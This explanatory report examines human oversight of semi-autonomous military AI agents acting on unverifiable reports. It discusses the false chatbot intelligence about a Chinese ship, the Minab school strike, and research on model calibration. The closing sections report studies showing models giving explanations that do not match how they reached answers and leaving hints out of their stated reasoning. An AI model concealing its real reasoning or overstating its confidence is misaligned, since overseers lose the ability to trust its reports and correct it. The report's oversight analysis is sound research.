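# Human oversight of semi-autonomous AI agents acting on unverifiable reports

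## Agents, overseers and reports that cannot be checked

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps. It searches for information, runs other software, keeps notes and chooses its next step based on what it has found so far. Armed forces have begun to use agents to read intelligence, draw conclusions and present options to commanders. Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, is responsible for what the agent does and can direct or stop it. In practice, the overseer does much of this by reading what the agent sends, so oversight is limited by how well the overseer can tell true statements from false ones. Sometimes the overseer has no way to do this, at least not before the decision is due.

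### Between a decision aid and an autonomous system

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an agent as a model with tools, memory and planning loops. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, define agents by their behaviour. They say a system shows agency when it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts without a person in between, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. They treat agency as a matter of degree.

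A decision aid has very little autonomy. An officer gives a route planner two ports and gets back the fastest route. The officer chooses the question and the inputs, and decides what to do with the answer. A fully autonomous system, once switched on, needs no permission for anything it does. A semi-autonomous agent chooses its own intermediate steps but needs human authority for some actions. For example, an agent assigned to track shipping in a strait may query a second radar, set aside an old sighting and pass part of the job to another program without asking, but it needs an officer's approval to send out an aircraft.

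Other sources use "semi-autonomous" differently. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons reserves it for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, while Breaking Defense (2026) applied it to more than 100,000 assistants that military and civilian staff built for themselves with a Google tool. The label does not show which parts of a task an agent can do unsupervised. Richard and colleagues cite an older division of automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An agent can acquire and analyse all the information unsupervised and still have no authority to carry out a decision.

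The boundary of what agents may do alone also shifts. Army Cyber Command is building what its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, calls an agent workforce to run, defend and attack computer networks. These are software agents with no sensors or weapons of their own. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Eubank described his staff deciding daily and weekly which tasks an agent may do alone and which a person should still check. He said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop".

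Responsibility does not move along with the boundary. Nichols wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, yet he grants that a person ordered into a post becomes answerable for it and an agent does not, so the commander must own every risk. (His own command experience with agents comes from a hobby: the ones in his basement hunt for underpriced computer hardware.)

### The path of a report

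A report here is any statement about the world or the agent's own work that someone may act on. One of Richard and colleagues' imagined systems maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It draws on surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reporting, and chooses which to query next. To add an invented detail, suppose a small vessel appears near the group at night.

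1. Observation: a ship's radar picks up a return four nautical miles out, closing at thirty knots.
2. Interpretation: the agent compares speed and heading with known patterns and classes the return as a fast attack craft. A smuggler's boat could have produced the same return.
3. Stored belief: the agent writes "fast attack craft" into its memory. "Belief" means no more than an entry that the program goes on to treat as true.
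4. Written report: the agent composes two sentences for the officer of the watch, with a proposal to fire warning shots.
5. The overseer's judgment: the officer reads the two sentences, perhaps glances at the radar display, and decides how far to rely on them.
6. Action: the ship fires, or holds its fire.

At the second step, the vessel could still have been a smuggler's boat, but that possibility is lost by the third unless somebody designed the memory to hold rival explanations. If the vessel lingers, the loss outlasts the officer's shift, because the imagined system carries its picture across watch rotations. The next officer sees the vessel labelled an attack craft and may never see the bare radar return. Provenance, a record of where the claim came from and how it was processed, would help. Here it would show that the claim rests on one return from one radar, classified by speed and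 heading.

An agent that chooses its own sources will base the choice partly on what is already in its memory, so a stored entry affects what the agent observes next. In a system of several agents, one agent's written report becomes the next one's observation. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system of this kind, in which agents at several levels of command exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data. A claim could be interpreted, stored and rewritten three or four times before a human reads it.

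These scenarios are thought experiments, and Richard and colleagues say that they inferred most of the difficulties from the design of agents and tested none of them. However, the last stage of the path has occurred in practice. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo led the US military to start planning a response in spring 2026.

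Reports about the agent's own work reach the officer in the same way. If the agent adds "allied reporting shows no match", the officer is relying on its claim that it ran a search. The officer would have to check that claim against the agent's activity log, which they may not be able to open.

### Two gaps

Checking can fail in two easily confused ways along this path. The agent may be unable to check what it receives. The radar return arrives as a position and a speed, and if the radar is faulty or an adversary is feeding it a false signal, the agent may not be able to tell from those numbers. The overseer may also be unable to check what the agent sends, because the officer has only two sentences and a proposal, and the grounds for them are in the agent's memory.

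Closing one of these gaps does not close the other. Even with a complete and honest log of every step the agent took, the officer will still get a false report if the radar signal is false. If the agent has three good sensors that agree, its report is sound, but an officer who sees only its two sentences still cannot tell that. The officer may then not act on a true warning, which is also a failure of oversight, though a less publicized one.

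The worst case is when both gaps are open at once, because each party's position then makes the other's harder to see. The agent passes on an unchecked claim in its own fluent prose. The officer takes "fast attack craft approaching" as something the agent has established, and relies on a check that never took place. When several agents work in a chain, the problem repeats at every handover, because an agent that receives another's summary is in roughly the same position as the officer.

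The gaps are even more closely linked when an agent is free to choose its sources. Richard and colleagues argue that this freedom already gives the agent a share in the decision, because the sources it queries determine the information from which the commander reasons. An officer who asks to see the evidence will normally see only what the agent collected, which will not include a sighting it never requested.

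### Why a report cannot be verified

A report is unverifiable if nobody can check it against independent evidence before the decision is due. Such a report may still be true, and it can become easy to verify a few hours after the deadline.

Sometimes a report cannot be checked in time. The vessel in the example is four miles off, travelling at thirty knots, and will arrive in eight minutes. A helicopter could identify it, and the officer has every right to that evidence, but the helicopter needs fifteen minutes to get there.

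Sometimes overseers cannot check a report because they are denied access to the evidence. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, allied nations each run their own system under their own secrecy rules, and a coalition system combines the outputs. Suppose one ally's system sends a summary saying that a certain freighter carries weapons, based on an intercepted message that the ally will not release. The freighter is two days from port, so the coalition's overseer has plenty of time to check the claim. If the summary is right, proof also exists, but the overseer is not allowed to see it.

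Sometimes there is no independent evidence to check a report against. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. A military user gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, then asks which units are likely to have readiness problems over the next sixty days. The system answers, and as Lee put it, "No single document contained that assessment." Lee was worried about secrecy, since the answer may be more sensitive than any of the files behind it. But the lack of a source document also means that an overseer can check every input and still be unable to verify the conclusion until the sixty days have passed.

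It helps to know which obstacle is present, because the remedies differ. If time is short, the overseer can delay the decision or keep the ship at a distance. If access is the problem, an agreement with the ally can provide it. If there is no independent evidence, neither remedy helps, and the overseer has to collect new evidence or decide under doubt. For example, another hour of study won't help verify a contact that only one sensor picked up. Either party can face these obstacles. An agent may lack permission to query a database that its overseer could open in a minute, in which case the overseer should open it.

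Time is different because the users of a system partly set their own deadlines. An agent that delivers a report ten minutes sooner could give the overseer ten more minutes to check it, but it could equally lead a headquarters to expect decisions ten minutes sooner. Which happens depends on the command and very little on the software.

### What the US military has in use

The US Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, runs a general AI platform called GenAI.mil. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch memo, as summarised in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025), describes a service for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, authorised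 to handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of secret). The department later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026.

Agents came to the platform in spring 2026 with Agent Designer, which lets staff build their own without writing code. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists uses such as generating after-action reports, turning images into memos and analysing financial data. The first two produce reports, meaning statements on which someone else may act. Staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, an official told Breaking Defense, and ran them about 180,000 times a week. That is fewer than two runs per agent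 per week, and since a popular agent can account for thousands of runs, the typical one must run even less often. With so short a history, its overseer has almost no track record to judge it by. By June, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office put the number of agents in the hundreds of thousands (CDAO, 2026).

The official rule for human oversight on GenAI.mil is Hegseth's order to all personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", as reported in eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. This places the whole burden of checking on users, who may lack the time or the means. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) recalled telling a team that owed Congress a report, and had fewer people than usual to produce it, to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. A team short of people to write a report is presumably also short of people to check one.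 Users may also have trouble reaching the sources. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, said in October that the platform brings models to existing data, including repositories that users previously could not effectively access, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Those users will have trouble checking a summary of such a repository unless the agent points them to the exact document.

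Capt. Ryan Hetrick, whose team builds tools on GenAI.mil and other military platforms, said that the team's Spot Report Agent cut a reporting process for the World Cup task force from about twenty minutes to ninety seconds. That is pure gain if the twenty minutes were spent on formatting, but if people spent some of that time phoning to confirm what had happened, part of the saving came from doing less verification.

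Agent Network is much closer to combat. The department announced it in June 2026 as one of seven priority AI projects, led by the Chief Digital and AI Office and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. Officials said in MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting, with humans in supervisory roles.

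The department is emphatic that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If that is right, commanders have authority over the last step of the path, but the agents still scan the sources, interpret them and write up the options. A commander who is shown three options cannot choose a fourth that the agents left out. Human intelligence staffs also filter what commanders see, and the department has promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight "throughout development and fielding". But the announcement names no headquarters where the system is already at work, so for now the public cannot judge its performance. Richard and colleagues, who take the announcement as their starting point, doubt that present test methods can support so broad an assurance for agents, though they allow that classified programmes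 may have solved problems that the open literature has not.

An intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network sounded less certain than the press release, telling Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). Intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

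The best outside evidence on monitoring comes from the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. In October 2026 it published a survey of ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the department's guidelines call for monitoring. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the guidelines across the department had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

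## How a false report reaches the point of action

The false report about the Chinese ship nearly led US forces to board it, without anyone needing to lie. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September 2026. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, the list of its declared cargo, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and US forces, at war with Iran that spring, prepared to board the ship.

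### From a manifest to a boarding party

According to Hindustan Times, the query concerned intelligence reporting on the manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst therefore began with indirect information about the cargo, because a shipper had declared it and someone else had reported on the declaration. The people who wrote that reporting could have told any caller what the manifest listed and how they had obtained it.

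The chatbot combined this material with public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and drew its conclusion. This is the first point at which a reader would be unable to tell what was in the sources from what the program inferred. As a hypothetical example, suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps and an intercept named the buyer. "Components of a nuclear weapons programme" would then be the chatbot's inference, since neither source contained that claim. The analyst could have compared the answer with the sources, or asked a specialist in nuclear equipment about the item.

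The retellings differ on a detail that affects how easy that comparison was. In the Hindustan Times account, the chatbot drew on signals intelligence held by the government, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it in. The analyst had presumably read the intercepts if they picked them out themselves, but may have seen only the answer if the chatbot fetched them.

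The second use of AI then obscured the first. Officials learned of the chatbot only when they examined the report closely, so its role cannot have been obvious to an ordinary reader. The analyst knew, and may have been the only person who did. A supervisor could have found out in a minute by asking who had identified the material, but the published accounts mention no second reader before the report went out.

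Once the report circulated, its recipients could see the finished document but not the conversation behind it. Commanders treated it as accurate and began to prepare an interception, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A boarding team is even further from that conversation, because it works from a plan that already assumes the ship is carrying nuclear cargo. Any headquarters that received the report could have asked what it was based on before passing it on.

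According to CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the material, so they must have had something to compare its answer with. The report was therefore unverified rather than unverifiable by the definition used here, and the check that stopped the operation might have worked just as well on the day the analyst sent the report out. Without that check, the next one would have been the boarding, which would have revealed what was in the hold at the risk of an armed clash with China.

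### What reformatting does to a claim

Putting a claim into a standard format adds no evidence for it. A reader who knew the history of the nuclear claim would have trusted it no more in the report than in the chat window.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as a reliable source. This habit made sense when a person had to write every such report, because the format was a rough sign that someone trained had spent time on the sources. A program can now produce the same headings and confident prose in seconds, whether or not anyone has read the sources. The format is then no longer a sign of that work, but the report looks the same to readers, so they have no reason to trust it less.

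Reformatting a chatbot's answer can also remove its caveats. A chatbot might say that an item "could be consistent with" enrichment equipment, and a second program, told to write a crisp report, might then say that "the vessel is carrying" such equipment. CNN has not published the chatbot's answer, so outsiders can't tell whether reformatting removed a caveat from it.

One line about the claim's source would have preserved most of the important context: "A chatbot identified the cargo from reporting on the manifest; no specialist has confirmed this." The line has to stay attached to the claim, because if it is in a note at the end of the document, the next staff officer will copy the sentence about nuclear components into a briefing without the note.

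The format will probably become an even weaker sign that a human did the work. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report the CIA produced entirely with AI, and says the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. If the CIA labels such reports, readers will at least know that AI wrote them, but readers of the ship report had every reason to think an analyst had identified the cargo.

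According to Ynet, several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. They also worried that younger analysts would trust the tools too readily, a tendency called automation bias. One source said the ship was not an isolated case and that AI tools had produced other hallucinations (false statements that sound credible) across the intelligence community. This claim comes from one unnamed person and includes no count, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

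### How far to trust the account

CNN's story rests on four unnamed sources. Two described the preparations to board, and one of those two and a third source described the aircraft. A single source supplied the story's best-known phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

These details began to shift within about a day. Ynet credits all four sources with the boarding preparations, and The Indian Express splits the two phrases between two people. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific, but CNN says only "a special operations command analyst" and gives the Hawaii headquarters as the origin of the underlying reporting. An analyst in Hawaii might have known the people who wrote that reporting, whereas one posted elsewhere would have received it as finished text.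 A summary line in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the material to the analyst, not the chatbot. Many outlets carried the story, but all were repeating CNN, so they count as one account.

Slashdot's quotation, Ynet and The Maritime Executive all credit "officials" with catching the error, but none identifies the unit or explains why they took a second look. The reason matters because if a routine review before any boarding caught the mistake, the safeguards worked, though alarmingly late, whereas if one officer had a hunch, the US military was lucky.

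CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. "Entirely false" could mean that it held furniture, or that it held industrial equipment for an innocent buyer, which would be a far more understandable mistake. CNN also could not identify the tool. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil but does not settle the question. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a government label is little evidence of accuracy, though it may indicate which secret files the tool could access.

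Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. Engadget also asked the Defense Department about the story and promised to add any reply to its article, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The coverage from those first days contains no official confirmation or denial.

The case is indirect evidence about agents, because the analyst chose to ask the question and send the report, and the chatbot had no authority to act. An agent with permission to search, write and distribute could do all three itself, which would remove the one person known to have understood where the claim came from. But if the agent kept an activity log, someone who read it could also learn that a model had identified the cargo. It is unclear from this case which effect would be larger.

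### The warning that never arrived

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The best account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from officials involved in it, who spoke anonymously to reporters in September. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). A UN-backed fact-finding mission also gives more than 150 (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Iranian state television gives 168 (Press TV, *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre*, 2026), and an early news aggregator summary gave about 175 to 180 (Particle News, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*).

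The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military area. Commercial satellite images from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, but recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

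It is unclear how explicit the warning was. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a note identifying one target as a school. The Free Press Journal describes only observations about modifications, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* likewise reports that the analyst flagged changes. A note identifying a school should have taken the site off any target list, while a note about new walls would have been a reason to look again, which a hurried planner could have read and ignored.

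The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on pictures about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal. But the commercial images with the football field were taken before early 2019, which is seven years before the strike. Either the military's pictures were more than seven years old, or they showed the buildings and nobody recognised them as a school.

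Time was also short. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking one target against fresh imagery took an hour (an illustrative assumption), checking 1,000 would take 125 people an eight-hour shift. But the Minab entry had been in the database for years, so the wartime deadline explains only why nobody caught the error in the last stage before the strike. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose safer ways to strike. None of their members reviewed the site, officials said in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

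### The dispute over AI's part in Minab

US Central Command, which carried out the strike, used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines more than 150 data inputs for targeting and other command work. According to Zee News, preparing proposed target lists had previously taken staff hours, and Maven let them do much of this work in minutes. Officials in the inquiry said some personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for data quality or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

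Both statements can be true. If nobody had given Maven the job of finding stale entries, the software did what its contract required, while its users relied on a check that did not exist. Palantir later added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the matter said these functions had already found some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version checked less than some of its users believed. The new functions might still have missed the Minab error, because Maven could not have found the 2019 remarks if it had no connection to the system that held them.

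Others reject the emphasis on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the early Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. Commanders also have a legal duty to verify targets. Shanahan added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Early in the campaign, Central Command's spokesman, Capt. Timothy Hawkins, said the command's AI tools do not make targeting decisions or replace humans, as quoted in Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*.

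The inquiry officials also blame people, in part for expecting too much of the software, so the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. Outsiders cannot settle whether planners without Maven would have looked at the school more carefully. They would have had the same wrong database entry, but they might have spent longer on it, or they might have run out of time and approved a shorter list that still included Minab. Military Times reports that officials had not yet answered a question central to the inquiries, whether a human verified the target.

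That answer may take a while. The Pentagon opened its investigation in March, and officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the report has not been released. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

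The Minab case is weaker evidence about agents than the ship case, because the accounts do not describe Maven choosing its own steps toward a goal, and the false entry was older than the war. The users' mistaken belief about what the software checked is still relevant, because an overseer can just as easily have the same belief about an agent.

### Two failures that need different remedies

Information failed in opposite ways in the ship and school cases, though both could be classed as AI errors in the same war. A false claim about the ship gained authority as it was passed on, because each reader could see less of its origin than the one before. In Minab, a true observation stayed where the analyst had entered it, while an older claim still had the authority of the official database.

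Provenance would help in both cases, but it would have to record different things. Readers of the ship report needed to know who or what had identified the cargo. The planners needed to know how old their information was. An entry marked "military facility, last reviewed before 2017" would have given them a reason to check it again, whereas "military facility" alone looked settled. But even a complete history of the target entry would not have shown them the 2019 remarks. To find those, someone had to connect the two systems or search both before approving a strike.

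If the military had required a second analyst to trace every AI-assisted report to its sources before anyone acted on it, the analyst would probably have stopped the ship report within hours. But in Minab, the analyst would have traced the target to the authoritative database, found the school listed there as a military site, and approved it.

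## How machine reports differ from human reports

The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship judged a chatbot's claim the way they had learned to judge reports from people. Much of that skill depends on knowing how people behave, such as how scouts make mistakes and how doubt sounds over a radio. A good deal of that knowledge fails when a language model produces the report. But a model can also be checked in some ways that a human witness can't, and an overseer who thinks of it as a worse human witness will miss those checks.

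### Errors and who pays for them

A scout usually gets things wrong for reasons an officer can guess, such as darkness, exhaustion, or having been told to expect tanks and mistaking lorries for them. A language model writes its report piece by piece, choosing text that fits what came before. When it has the evidence in front of it, that text is usually a true sentence about the evidence, but when the evidence is missing, a sentence that only sounds right may fit just as well. Nothing in the report shows the reader which sentences are which.

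Machine errors can therefore turn up where a person would hardly ever go wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes an example from the writing of his own paper. Anthropic's model Fable 5 gave him accurate tables from his results, mixed with three unsupported claims about the paper and its design. The false parts read just like the true ones, and he caught them only by pressing the model on inconsistencies. A human assistant who compiled the tables correctly would almost certainly have known what experiment they came from. With a person, then, one accurate sentence is a reason to trust the next, and with a model it is a much weaker reason. (This was a single incident, so it gives no error rate.)

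A model does not get tired or frightened, and it can read a hundred documents while an analyst reads one, but it can still miss what is in them. Sánchez gave the flagship models of six companies 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents. The models answered 83 to 89 per cent correctly when he supplied only the documents that held the answers, and 68 to 81 per cent when they had to search the whole archive. He did not test human analysts, who also miss things in archives, so the drop doesn't show that people would do better.

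Human and machine reporters also differ in what they can lose if they are wrong. A scout who reports a clear road may have to drive down it, and an analyst can lose a career. A model loses nothing, and Sánchez points out that the person who signs the assessment is the one who could face a court-martial. A colleague who says "I'm sure" is partly expressing a willingness to take the blame, which the same words from a model don't convey.

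However, having something to lose also gives people a reason to hide things. A captain whose promotion depends on the unit's readiness figure has a motive to round it up. A model that compiles the same figure from maintenance records has no promotion to protect, although its training may have biased it in other ways.

### Doubt, second tellings and records

An officer can hear hesitation in a scout's voice over the radio. After a few months together, the officer will also know that this scout says "possibly" where others would say "yes". A model's prose is about equally fluent whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The difference is smaller when the human report is written, since the reader can't hear the scout's voice. An overseer can also require an agent to put a probability on every claim in a long report, which few human staffs would have time to do.

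Repeating a question also works differently with a model. An officer can learn something if a scout's second account contradicts the first, but the scout remembers the first account, so the second isn't independent of it. An overseer can ask a model the same question in twenty separate sessions, none of which contains the earlier answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers can vary. If the analyst had asked about the ship's cargo twenty times and got "nuclear components" only eleven times, that would have been a warning. Twenty identical answers would have been less reassuring than they look, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Repeating the question within one session is even less informative, because the first answer is then part of the text that the model is continuing.

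An agent's speed both helps and hinders oversight. If an analyst writes ten reports a day and gets one wrong, while an agent writes a thousand and gets twenty wrong, the agent's error rate is two per cent against the analyst's ten, but its overseer has twenty false reports to find among a thousand. Many desks may also use the same model and so receive the same error. On the other hand, an agent could go through a target database overnight and list every entry that nobody had reviewed for five years, which might well have included the entry for the school in Minab.

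The clearest advantage of machine reports is that they can be easier to investigate afterwards. Nobody can replay what a scout saw, but a well-designed agent can store every document it opened, every search it ran and the version of the model that wrote the report. An investigator can then run the task again with one input changed. This works only if somebody keeps the records and shows them to the people who need them. In the ship case, the report's readers never saw the conversation behind it. Sánchez wants every claim to come with a "receipt", a pointer to the exact evidence that a third party can open and compare. An ordinary citation isn't enough, because a model can generate one as easily as any other text, and a receipt doesn't help a reader who has no clearance to open the document.

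### What a stated confidence is worth

If an agent marks 100 reports as 90 per cent certain and 70 of them prove true, its confidence is 20 points too high. If 90 prove true, the agent is well calibrated at that level, but a reader still can't tell from the confidence rating which ten reports are false.

An agent can also be perfectly calibrated without helping its overseer decide which reports to check. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, it could simply mark every report "70 per cent". For this reason researchers often use the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better. The hundred reports marked 90 per cent, of which 70 were true, score 0.25. Marking them all 70 per cent would have lowered the score to 0.21, and giving the true reports higher probabilities than the false ones could have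 lowered it much further.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score on 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of these were unanswerable for anyone who had not been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25 per cent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

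The best models and the volunteer scored about the same, but the score also depends on how many answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5 per cent. If each had given their average accuracy as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored about 0.143 and the volunteer about 0.208. By varying their confidence from question to question, the volunteer halved that figure, while Gemini cut its figure by a little over a quarter. By this measure the volunteer was better at telling good answers from bad ones, though a second volunteer might have done much worse.

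Averages understate how much difficulty affects whether a model is overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 under a plan registered in advance. Average confidence was 88 per cent and average accuracy was 79 per cent. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34 per cent on average, but the true chance was just under 10 per cent. Over the whole test, though, models built for step-by-step reasoning came within a percentage point of the truth on average, while chat models were about 14 points too confident.

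Sánchez's results cover newer models. In his full archive, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Those answers averaged 98 per cent confidence and were right about 81 per cent of the time. Fable 5's most confident answers averaged about 94 per cent confidence and were right about 89 per cent of the time. His automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers for their format, so the true gaps are probably smaller. The same problem affects his finding that 72 per cent of all wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half. The study also has only 41 questions and a single author, who works at a company. Still, a gap of 17 points for one leading model and 5 for another is a good reason to measure the calibration of the particular model in use.

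Even a model that is often right is poor at saying when it is right. One explanation, from the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a stated confidence is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. The problem is clearest in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct. A ship or patrol without a network connection might have to rely on a model of about that size.

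Better information may be available inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hold a fairly well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, but that the confidence they state follows an almost unrelated internal pattern. The researchers made the stated confidence considerably more accurate by reading the accuracy signal and adjusting the output to match. An overseer can't get a comparable reading from a human scout. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which sellers of commercial models seldom give, and without it the overseer has only the stated number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations found that the wording of the request had a large effect on that number, and that no method was best everywhere.

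These tests used exam questions, trivia, life tables or financial documents, not military reports. If stated confidence also becomes less reliable as questions get harder there, it will be least reliable on the hard questions that overseers have the most trouble checking.

### How readers take confident wording

Readers can limit the harm of an overconfident report by discounting it, but the evidence suggests they don't discount enough. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal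 confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

The participants were members of the public answering quiz questions. A trained intelligence officer might be more careful, but is also busier. The second result is more useful to a headquarters, which can control the wording of its reports more easily than the scepticism of its readers. Writing "Probably a fast attack craft; a smuggler's boat would look the same on radar" instead of "fast attack craft approaching" adds two seconds of reading time.

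### The reasons a model gives

An overseer who doubts an agent's conclusion will ask for its reasons. The agent will give some, but they may have had little to do with how it reached the conclusion.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

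Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The finding that stated confidence has its own internal pattern, separate from the signal of accuracy, suggests that the underlying problem remains.

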